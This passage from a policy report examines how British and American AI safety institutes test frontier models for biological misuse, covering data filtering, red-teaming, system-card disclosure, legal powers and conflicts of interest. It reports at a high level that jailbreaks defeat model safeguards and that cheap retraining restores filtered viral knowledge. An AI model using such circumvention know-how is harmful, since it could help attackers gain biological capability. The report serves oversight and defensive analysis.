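An open-weight developer therefore can't use the example safety case, which relies on a promise to correct problems within a month. Google DeepMind distinguishes such cases, which are based on protective measures, from "inability" cases, in which the developer argues that its model is not capable enough to be dangerous. Open-weight developers can still make an inability case, but only until their models become that capable. Using outside data, AISI estimated in December 2025 that open models were four to eight months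 behind closed ones. If that gap holds, an ability that a company guards with filters and bans today would be available without them in less than a year. Open-weight developers could also argue that society's defences, such as the screening of DNA orders, are strong enough to cope with a dangerous model.

### Leaving dangerous data out

Developers of open-weight models can also try to keep the model from learning dangerous material by removing it from the training data. The knowledge is then missing from the weights themselves, so a user can't get it back simply by switching off a safeguard.

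Filtering training data looked promising for language models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reported that models trained without text on dual-use biology were as capable in general as other models, and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing material. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Stephen Casper of AISI, a co-author, told the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

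AISI's next study reached a less optimistic conclusion. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a single retraining run of 10,000 steps, the length used in the earlier work, costs about $50 for an attacker who has suitable data and the skill to use it.

In October 2026, AISI and partners including the University of Oxford and SecureBio published a study of biological AI tools. Some developers of these tools already filter their training data. For example, the developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants or other complex organisms. Other researchers had already retrained Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities, but without an unfiltered version for comparison, they could not tell how much of the lost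 performance they had recovered. The new study measured how much performance such retraining recovers.

The team trained protein models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out viral proteins mostly affected the models' predictions about those proteins, as intended, and the effect grew with model size. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins (plausible range 13% to 60%), but 99% as much for other proteins.

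The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing data and measured the cost of getting them to match the unfiltered ones. The computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model, so filtering wasn't a serious obstacle at the sizes tested. It might become one for much bigger models, because the cost rose with size, and the largest model needed three to six times as much computing as the next largest.

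These results come from a single model design, already relatively weak on viral proteins, and the team trained each model only once. In the largest model, one family of viruses accounted for more than three-quarters of the performance lost on the main language-modelling task, so the filter's average effect is a poor guide to its effect on most other families. The $80 figure excludes the work of finding the data, although most of the relevant protein data is public. The tests measured ability with viral proteins, which is far short of the ability to cause harm.

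A model trained without a family of viruses mostly failed to make up for the gap by learning from other families, which suggests a better defence. If governments or journals controlled access to new data on the most dangerous pathogens, an attacker might have nothing to retrain the model with. Such controls would not affect data already in public databases. The researchers withheld their models and retraining code because they had shown that the safeguard is easy to reverse. Righetti and colleagues reach a similar view of filtering in general, that it slows or deters attackers rather than blocking them.

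### What a public red team adds

For a hosted model, the company's own red team can start earlier than outside testers, knows more about the system, and can learn from real attacks in the company's logs. But Clymer and colleagues recommend that testers hold no shares in the developer and gain nothing from a release, because a tester who wants the model released has a reason to stop looking for weaknesses. A civil servant would normally meet that condition, whereas many employees of AI companies would not.

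An institute that tests several companies' models can also compare their safeguards, which no single company can do. A developer whose safeguards last 30 minutes under testing may think they are strong until it learns that a competitor's last five hours. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have both complained that the British and American institutes test differently, according to Raconteur. The complaint is reasonable, because how long a safeguard lasts depends on AISI's testers as well as on the model.

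An institute can compare only the models it receives. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share several other new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. During those weeks, the only red-team results AISI could consult may have been the companies' own.

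Either kind of red team can prove that a weakness exists by finding a jailbreak, but neither can prove that safeguards will hold. A failed search shows only that these testers did not find a jailbreak in the time they had. Ten testers working 100 hours each spend 1,000 hours attacking the model. If 100,000 curious users each spend an hour trying to jailbreak the model after its release, they will spend 100 times as many hours, and only one of them has to succeed and post the result.

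Red teams also cannot observe the people whom safeguards are meant to discourage. If a would-be attacker stops using a company's model after his third ban, the company's records won't show whether he abandoned the plan or downloaded an open-weight model.

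## What happens after a finding

A jailbreak that government testers find still works until the company fixes it. After a serious biological finding, the institute normally tells the company privately, the company fixes what it can, and the testers try again. Ministers and security agencies may also hear about it. The public may eventually read a sentence or two in the system card, the safety report a company publishes with a new model. AISI and CAISI control only some of these steps.

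### From the tester's desk to the public

The institute's scientists first have to decide whether the finding is real. A second tester can often repeat a jailbreak quickly. A surprising capability takes longer to confirm because specialists must judge whether the model's answers would work. They may still disagree when the model is released.

Next, the institute reports to the company. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a case where this went well. Each institute tested several versions of Anthropic's filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found weaknesses before and after release, and Anthropic kept sending them newer versions to attack. Cybersecurity researchers similarly tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public. AISI has explored with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre how well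 such methods suit AI safeguards.

The company then decides what to do. NIST says the American agreements support "voluntary product improvements", which fairly describes the center's influence. A capability finding is harder to act on than a jailbreak, because a company can't easily remove knowledge from a finished model. It can instead strengthen the safeguards, restrict who uses the model or hold it back. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Anthropic therefore passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, Opus 5, and acknowledges that professional biologists can't yet use Fable 5 for their research.

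A finding can easily stall at the retest, since testers need more time with the model and the company may not want to move its launch date. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised US government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. It did not promise to wait until the testers were satisfied with a repair.

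An institute can also brief its own government. In Britain, findings can reach the top of government quickly because AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes. In the United States, specialists from other agencies discuss results through the TRAINS taskforce. But a briefing achieves little if the minister has no power to act or follows other advice.

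Publication is the last step, and it doesn't always happen. Transformer reports that the Trump administration stopped the American center from publishing its model assessments in June 2026. If an institute publishes nothing, the only public account of its test may be in the company's system card, and the company decides what to include.

### What the system cards disclose

OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 gives the American center's biological result in one sentence. The center had access to a version close to the launch model and another that refused less often. It worked with other parts of the government to examine whether these models could give technical help to biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. The tests did not indicate a "broad increase" in such capabilities compared with a version of GPT-5 without refusals.

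The card includes no score and omits the number of scenarios and experts the center used. A reader can't tell whether there was a large increase in some narrow area, even if there was no "broad" one. The comparison is also less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI was already treating GPT-5 as highly capable in biology and had therefore given it stronger safeguards.

SecureBio's account in the same card is much fuller. Its staff tested two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April with the biological filters off. The later version outscored every human expert on tests of knowledge. The results for agents were less conclusive, partly because the model often refused. SecureBio did not test systematically for jailbreaks. It concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning was still a "critical biosecurity consideration".

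The two findings are compatible because SecureBio described how capable the model was, while the center described how much had changed since GPT-5. But someone who read only the center's sentence would be much less worried than someone who read both.

AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber abilities and safeguards, and the card is far more specific about the cyber results. The model had a success rate of 90.5%, plus or minus 12.9 points, on AISI's expert-level tasks and completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. AISI also published its own report on these abilities, so readers can compare its account with OpenAI's.

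The system card that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 in July lists five biological evaluations, none of them supplied by a government institute. All five were automated, and outside organisations such as SecureBio and Dyno Therapeutics helped develop them. Anthropic skipped expert red-teaming and trials with people because it judged that Opus 5 was no more capable than Mythos 5. Skipping them was reasonable if that judgement was right, but Opus 5 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 56% for Mythos 5, and Anthropic relied on other evidence to conclude that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model in this field. A government result would have been a useful check, especially as Anthropic now sends sensitive biology questions put to Fable 5 to Opus 5 instead.

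Transformer found that two other cards from 2026, one for GPT-5.6 and one for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, both listed several vulnerabilities in safeguards discovered by AISI and none discovered by the American center. The center may have found fewer, or it may have shared its findings on condition that they stay confidential.

AISI's own publications show the same imbalance between cyber and biology. By mid-November 2026 AISI had published cyber evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and, jointly with the American center, the Chinese model Kimi K3. Its publication list for 2025 and 2026 contains no biological evaluation of a single named frontier model. Its biological results appear in its trends report, which does not name the models, and in its studies of biological AI tools. Outsiders therefore have almost nothing to compare with a company's summary of a government biology test.

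### Publishing enough to check the work

Institutes have a good reason to withhold some of their findings. Outsiders need detail to judge whether a test was fair, but a list of the questions that a model answered correctly would show an attacker what to ask. Even a score alone can help an attacker choose a model, for example if an institute reported that one company's model scored highest on virology and that testers bypassed its safeguards in half an hour.

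Publishing a benchmark's scores but not its questions removes most of that danger. FedScoop reported that Scale AI did this with DualChem, its chemistry benchmark. If an institute finds a weakness in a model's safeguards, it could also wait until the company has fixed the weakness before publishing how long it took to find. Waiting achieves less with an open-weight model, but attackers can test such a model themselves anyway.

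Redacted reports allow more detail, provided readers can tell what kind of material is missing. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act lets companies redact their safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and justify the removal, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. An institute could adopt the same rule voluntarily.

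Only someone who has read the full record of an institute's tests can judge whether its public summary is fair. An institute could let outside scientists with security clearance inspect the tests and publish their opinion of the summary. Few virologists hold that clearance, and many of those who do probably work for the government already. The reviewers would also need to choose which tests to examine, because otherwise the institute could show them only its best work.

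A good first step would be to publish a minimum record of each test: the model version, the dates, whether the safeguards were on, the number of tasks, the model's overall score, the human comparison, the margin of error, and whether the company fixed any weakness before release. Nobody could learn to make a weapon from this record, as long as the institute gave only overall scores and did not show which step of an attack the model had made easier. The published results of AISI's cyber tests on GPT-5.5 already contain much of this information, and the case for withholding all of it in biology looks weak.

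### Whether an institute can stop a release

Neither AISI nor CAISI can block a release. Transformer found that nobody in the US federal government or at the leading companies is legally required to listen to CAISI, and that AISI has no direct regulatory powers. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which set up the voluntary testing framework, states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

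That framework also has little to do with biology. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* explains that a classified benchmark of cyber abilities determines which models the framework covers. A model with alarming biological abilities but ordinary hacking abilities would fall outside it. An official said in August that the administration had completed the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

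Britain has no comprehensive AI law. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told companies not to release systems whose risks they can't adequately control, and said the government would legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, replied that the plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). By then AISI had resumed testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after the American restrictions of September (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

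A government can stop a model even if its institute has no power to do so. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, even if they were in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality at login, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same ones.

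Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests. The American center tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for future models and to report malicious activity, according to a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

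The finding had consequences, but it came from another company, and the government's testers had little say in what followed. Transformer reports that the center seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but the outcome depended mainly on a contest among officials and business leaders with access to the president.

Export controls are also poorly suited to preventing biological misuse, because they restrict foreigners and an attacker could be American. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, such an attacker could have kept using the model throughout the ban.

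### Laws that can force a company to act

The EU has the strongest powers designed for acting on a finding. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. It can demand that a company reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. Biological risk counts as systemic because the code of practice lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among those signatories must assess. The AI Office is both the public tester and the enforcer, so its findings can lead directly to an order.

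A company that disobeys can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €40 billion a year, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. But these powers apply to models on the European market, so they are more useful for correcting a release than for preventing one. Recalling an open-weight model would remove it from official websites, but people could still use the copies they had downloaded.

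California's law defines catastrophic risk to include a model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon, if the possible harm is large enough. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. This gives companies a legal reason to mention government tests in a system card, although a sentence as short as the one in the GPT-5.5 card might be enough.

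The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents. In biology, that category covers harm that has already happened, so a tester's discovery that a model could help a novice would not normally count. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which equals about 13 minutes of sales for a company that sells $40 billion a year.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also covers biological weapons. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state, and it creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. That office could use an institute's findings, but its job is to supervise disclosure, not to test models for biological misuse.

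Illinois has added audit duties. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own safety framework will examine biology if the framework covers it, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's do. Unless the auditor can also test the model, the audit will resemble SecureBio's review of Anthropic's risk report more than an AISI evaluation.

None of these states can order a federal center such as CAISSI to test anything, though a company could cite the center's results in its disclosures. Congress could also override some of the state laws, as an early draft of the federal Great American AI Act would have done. Most Democrats considered that provision too broad.

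The voluntary White House accord is weaker than any of these laws. Panjabi (2026) writes in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that it covers biosecurity and calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight. But the companies largely decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on. The Associated Press reported that by November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. CAISSI therefore has no stated role in enforcing the accord. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what government testing is for if companies are also encouraged to evaluate themselves or hire evaluators.

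### Triggers fixed in advance

Raj Panjabi, who worked in the White House under President Biden, wants governments to decide before a crisis what counts as a serious risk. He describes a night in 2023 when the Situation Room told him that bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi advised waiting, because his team had already agreed that the warning sign would be sustained spread between people, and hospital data from the area showed nothing unusual. The rule guarded against both false alarms and missed emergencies.

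For AI he proposes three triggers and pairs each with an action:

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement | Independent red-teaming before release, in place of voluntary disclosure |
| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA company, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing tools for biological design systems |
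| Proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Wider screening by DNA companies, remote-controlled laboratories and makers of benchtop DNA machines |

These are better triggers than a model's answer to one dangerous question, because each concerns a step towards physical work. The actions are less convincing, because all three take months or years to put in place. A bipartisan Senate bill on screening has not advanced since January. The tracing tools would also have to exist before anyone could reliably notice the second trigger, since a DNA company can't easily tell whether a person or a model designed an order. Most of these actions should be taken now, whether or not a trigger is ever met.

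An institute could test for the first and third triggers, but "substantially" would need a numerical definition. People could already argue about whether the first trigger has been met, because AISI reports that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, while the largest trial found no significant benefit from AI on its main measure.

The main objection to automatic consequences is that it can be unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic says in the Opus 5 card that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes its threshold for known weapons. On one virology task, where Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable, Opus 5 scored 0.802, so close to the mark that chance variation between runs could have put it below.

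Laboratory trials have the same problem. Suppose a government banned a model whenever novices using it succeeded at least twice as often as novices without AI. In a trial the size of Active Site's, with the same 6.6% success rate in the internet group, a model that gave no help would be banned about 18% of the time, and one that really doubled the success rate would be allowed about 44% of the time.

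The objection is strong against bans but much weaker against modest, reversible steps. A borderline result could automatically trigger a longer test, a briefing for ministers and a short delay. If it proved to be a false alarm, the company would lose a few weeks. Anthropic already does something similar by treating models as if they had crossed its own threshold and applying the matching protections. This caution also has a drawback, since it prevents some biologists from using Fable 5.

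Safeguard failures are a firmer basis for requiring action than capability findings, because a tester can demonstrate a universal jailbreak and check whether a repair stops it. A rule could forbid the release of a highly capable model until the company has repaired every universal jailbreak its testers reported and the testers have tried again to break the safeguards. The rule should not require that they find no new jailbreaks, since AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

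Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a system for scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they unlock, how many harmful tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack and how easily others could find them. Anthropic designed it for cyberattacks after its models were suspended in June. The company notes that governments had no agreed standard at the time for deciding when to act. The last three criteria would apply fairly well to biology, but the first would again require measuring uplift, which is difficult.

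Someone must also have the authority to act on any trigger. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI has called for mandatory pre-release tests by the American center, and adds that such tests would favour large, well-funded companies. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that government should be able to "block unsafe deployments" through a fair and transparent statutory process. Congress's most ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, does not go that far. It would require frontier companies to have a licensed auditor but allow them to ignore the auditor's recommendations.

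## How independent the institutes are of the companies

If governments require companies to act on an institute's findings, companies will have more reason to try to influence the people who produce those findings. Even a finding without legal force can be valuable to a company, because the company can advertise it if it is favorable.

Economists call the general problem regulatory capture. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually get the regulation they want, because each firm has a lot at stake and each member of the public has very little. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), reserving the word for cases in which an industry's own actions have repeatedly turned policy away from the public interest and towards the industry's. By that standard, a donation or a former employee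 shows only that a company had a way to exert influence. Proving capture would also require evidence that the company made the tests softer or the reports vaguer.

An institute can be independent of the companies in some respects but not others. Outsiders can check who pays for it, where its staff come from and go to, who controls its access to models, who chooses what it tests, who decides what it publishes, and what legal protection it has.

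### Who pays

Taxpayers fund AISI's testing. AISI says it receives £66 million a financial year, and no company can reduce that sum by withdrawing a donation. Company money comes in through the Alignment Project, a fund AISI launched in July 2025 for outside researchers who study how to make AI systems behave as people intend. The fund started with just over £15 million, and its first backers included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

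OpenAI supplies about 21% of the fund and 47% of the £12 million that the AI Security Institute (AISI) added in February. The total corporate share is higher because the UK government also announced up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from AWS, and AISI lists Microsoft and Anthropic as backers.

AISI spends OpenAI's money on research grants, not on testing models. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, and biologists on AISI's Chem Bio team gain nothing directly from them. But AISI also looks for flaws in OpenAI's models, and a manager who hopes for more money from the company might prefer not to publish an embarrassing result just before asking for it. Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, is also on the fund's expert advisory board, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. That could give him some influence over which research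 the fund supports, but no obvious influence over AISI's tests.

AISI could reduce the risk by keeping its fundraisers separate from its testers and by asking for several years' contributions at once. It already has some distance from OpenAI's grant because an outside organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps administer it, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

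### What happened when drug companies paid their regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on industry money far more than AISI does. Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies have paid the agency a fee when they apply to sell a new medicine. These and other fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of the FDA's work on human drugs. In return, the agency agreed to deadlines for its decisions, and it renegotiates its performance goals with the industry every five years.

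The fees let the FDA hire more reviewers, and patients got new drugs sooner. The US General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs withdrawn for safety reasons rose slightly, from 3.10% of those approved between 1985 and 1992 to 3.47% of those approved between 1993 and 2000. A difference this small is weak evidence that the fees did harm.

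Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, the deadlines that companies had negotiated along with the fees caused the harm, and even a scrupulously honest reviewer could have run out of time.

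An AI institute could face the same pressure without taking any money, because companies already decide how long it may keep a model before release. The FDA's fees also have an advantage over the Alignment Project's gifts, because the law requires every applicant to pay, so a company can't cut off the money after an unfavourable decision.

A government could fund testing with a similar levy on AI developers, as long as it did not let them negotiate testing times in return. The cost would be small. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* puts Anthropic's operating expenses last year at more than $12 billion, and AISI's annual budget is about $88 million, roughly 0.7% of that. The main drawback is that an agency funded by levies may start to think of the companies as its customers. General taxation avoids that problem but can leave an institute as short of money as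 CAISSI.

### Credits for the Biosecurity Lab

Companies contribute much more to AIBL, which will use AI to detect outbreaks and develop countermeasures. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models, according to the government text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. The government is adding £100 million of public money.

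If both companies give the full amount, they will supply two-thirds of the £300 million, and each will give as much as the government. If OpenAI kept its promise and Anthropic gave nothing, the companies' share would be half. The government also hopes to attract philanthropic donations, which would lower either share.

But these shares treat a pound of credit as equal to a pound of cash. AIBL can spend cash on a virologist's salary, laboratory time or a rival's model, while a credit buys only what the donor sells. A credit may also cost the donor less than its face value. If, for illustration, running the models costs the companies 40% of the price they charge, their £200 million in credits would cost them £80 million, or 44% of the combined cost to all three contributors. The credits could be worth even less to AIBL if it would have chosen to spend only £50 million on AI models.

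Credits also shape what a lab does. Scientists who can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for free will probably build their software around them, and may then find it expensive to switch when the credits run out. They may choose projects that use a lot of AI even where extra laboratory staff would help more. AIBL could also become good publicity for its donors, who can point to vaccine research when critics accuse them of creating biological risks.

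These drawbacks are real, but they matter less for AIBL than they would for a tester, because AIBL isn't responsible for deciding whether Anthropic's latest model is dangerous. If a donor's model is poor at finding vaccine candidates, the lab will learn this from its experiments and have good reason to try another. A tester funded in the same way could please its donor by missing a danger, and the failure might go unnoticed until someone misused the model.

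That reasoning would no longer apply if ministers later asked AIBL to assess models or their safeguards. AIBL's description leaves some room for this, since the lab is supposed to improve understanding of biological threats, including those that AI makes possible. The government has not yet settled the details of AIBL's scientific advisory committee, so it could keep the donors' employees off the committee. The government could also publish the contracts for the credits and guarantee the lab's right to publish unfavourable comparisons of donors' models. A cash reserve for buying other companies' models would make that right more useful.

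### People who have worked for both sides

AISI's scientific leaders have worked at the companies. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist until recently, came from Google DeepMind. AISI's top managers have more often come from government. Henry de Zoete, who became director in August 2026, had long advised the government on technology and had founded a start-up, and his interim predecessor returned to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

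Staff who join an institute from a company may keep their friendships there, their shares and their habits of thought. The habits of thought are the hardest to detect. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak argued that regulators can adopt an industry's views without being offered anything, because they identify with its people, respect their status or move in the same circles.

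In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving writes that when he left DeepMind, he believed most of the safety research he cared about was better done inside AI companies, where he would have more computing power and deeper access to models. He now calls that "a bad take" and partly blames his "AI lab blinders", which two years outside seem to have corrected. In his view, safety work at companies falls within a fairly narrow range, partly because of groupthink. He is leaving AISI to start a non-profit but will continue to advise the institute.

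Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, had invested in Anthropic before he joined the government in June 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) sets out what he agreed to do. He sold his shares in Anthropic and three other AI companies at June 2023 prices, so that he would not profit from anything that happened after his appointment. He also arranged to gain nothing from his stake in Stability AI. He is still a partner at Plural, an investment firm, but takes no part in its decisions on companies within AISI's scope.

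The sale price matters because The Indian Express reported that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. Ignoring dilution, a £10,000 stake at the first valuation would be worth £2.25 million at the second. Few people could judge Anthropic's models completely impartially while holding such a stake, so Hogarth's agreement removed a serious conflict of interest at great cost to himself.

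The terms for AISI's leaders took time to become public. In October 2024 the department only partly met a request for the declarations of Matt Clifford and Saul Klein, two government advisers who held shares in the AI company Faculty (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024)). By February 2025 it had published detailed registers for Clifford and Hogarth.

It is less clear which rules cover AISI's ordinary testers. British civil servants must declare relevant interests, but the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page covers pay, vetting and nationality requirements without setting out a policy on shares in AI companies. A tester who used to work at OpenAI, for example, may hold shares that are difficult to sell. AISI could easily publish a rule barring staff from testing models made by companies in which they have a financial interest.

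### From adviser to Anthropic

Clifford moved in the opposite direction, from government to a company. He was the prime minister's representative to the Bletchley Park summit and joined AISI's advisory board in November 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) also refers to him as the institute's vice-chair. In January 2025 he became the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that he joined Anthropic in September 2026 to run its relations with governments outside North America.

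Clifford at first planned to stay on as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science and was an early backer of the Alignment Project. Officials learned of his plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August, before the public knew about the job. He would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and would not use ARIA's information to help it. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest" in the committee's letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford decided to resign two days later.

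The science minister, McDonald (2026), told Onwurah in his reply that Clifford would remain until 6 November under tighter terms. During that time, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every two weeks on how it used the safeguards. Onwurah had asked whether any conflict was too serious to manage by recusal. McDonald did not name one, but he ordered a review of how his department handles conflicts.

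The dispute was about ARIA, and neither letter discusses Clifford's role at AISI. The 2025 register lists his seat on AISI's advisory board as ongoing, but he may have left it before he joined Anthropic. Either way, he now represents a company that AISI tests, and he presumably knows how AISI's leaders think and who in government listens to them.

The conditions of his adviser's contract published in the register included no waiting period before he could work for an AI developer, though he had to keep confidential information to himself. He also had to freeze his AI investments and sell his stake in Faculty. For ten weeks after the appointment, he had to stay out of investment decisions at his venture capital firm and could not advise the AI companies it had backed.

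On 24 October, Reid quoted Clifford praising AIBL on Anthropic's behalf, when Clifford was due to remain ARIA's interim chair for another two weeks. This does not appear to break McDonald's terms, since Clifford spoke for Anthropic and about a different organisation, and it isn't evidence that he influenced the deal. But it does show that Britain relies on a small group of people for this work, who often have roles in both government and industry.

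Other senior politicians have made similar moves. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister because companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", now advises Anthropic and Microsoft. The committee that reviewed former ministers' jobs warned that his position could offer "unfair access and influence" (Bicer, 2026, *British politicians under scrutiny as many move into AI industry roles*). It barred him from lobbying the government for Anthropic, and he says he will give his earnings to charity. George Osborne, a former chancellor, has joined OpenAI.

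People have also moved between the American center and the companies. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, became the center's head of AI safety in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left the government in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Federal law bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. It also restricts the work they may do for a new employer, such as lobbying their old agency on matters they handled.

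### Whether the revolving door makes officials lenient

The pay gap between government and industry gives testers a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. Most AISI staff can earn at most about $194,000 a year, and The Indian Express reported that many had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. People who accept such a loss are probably less interested in money than most, but few could ignore it for a whole career. Even without a job offer, a tester might hesitate to embarrass a likely future employer.

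The hope of a better job can also make officials stricter. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues followed the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. Overall, the prospect of outside work seemed to make the lawyers pursue cases harder, perhaps because a tough record showed law firms their skill, but the researchers found some signs of leniency in part of the sample.

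The comparison between the SEC and AISI is encouraging for red-teamers, because finding a difficult jailbreak makes a tester more attractive to every AI company. The comparison is weaker for the people who write up the results. The law firms in the SEC study were mostly not the defendants, whereas a tester who recommends delaying a model may be criticising a future employer. A scientist who describes an ambiguous biological result mildly in a report gains no reputation for toughness but also antagonises no one.

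Long bans on joining companies would reduce this risk, but would also make hiring much harder for an institute that already pays far less than companies do. A more proportionate rule would take staff off a company's models as soon as they began discussing a job there, and would bar them from representing the company to the institute for a year or two after they left. Publishing an annual count of where recruits come from and where leavers go would take almost no work. The stricter rules should apply to directors and senior advisers, who have more influence and can more easily wait before taking a company job.

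### Scale AI and the American benchmark

CAISI relies for at least one of its tests on a private company with financial ties to the developers being tested. Scale AI signed a research agreement with the center in February 2025 and later built the chemistry benchmark DualChem. In June 2025 Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale for more than $14 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Scale also sells training data to AI developers.

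Scale could favor Meta's models without falsifying a score, by choosing questions they do well on or by marking refusals in a way that suits them. It could also let test material leak into training data, which would make the test useless for models trained on it. Scale has a commercial reason to prevent a leak, because a contaminated benchmark would damage its reputation with the government.

The known facts count against the suspicion that the arrangement favours Meta. The agreement came four months before Meta bought its stake in Scale, so the stake can't explain why the center chose Scale. The center also chose the subject, and Scale keeps the questions secret. But Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that the company could build such tests "over and over again" for any subject the government cares about. This suggests a more ordinary conflict of interest, since a firm that sells tests benefits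 when the government thinks it needs many of them.

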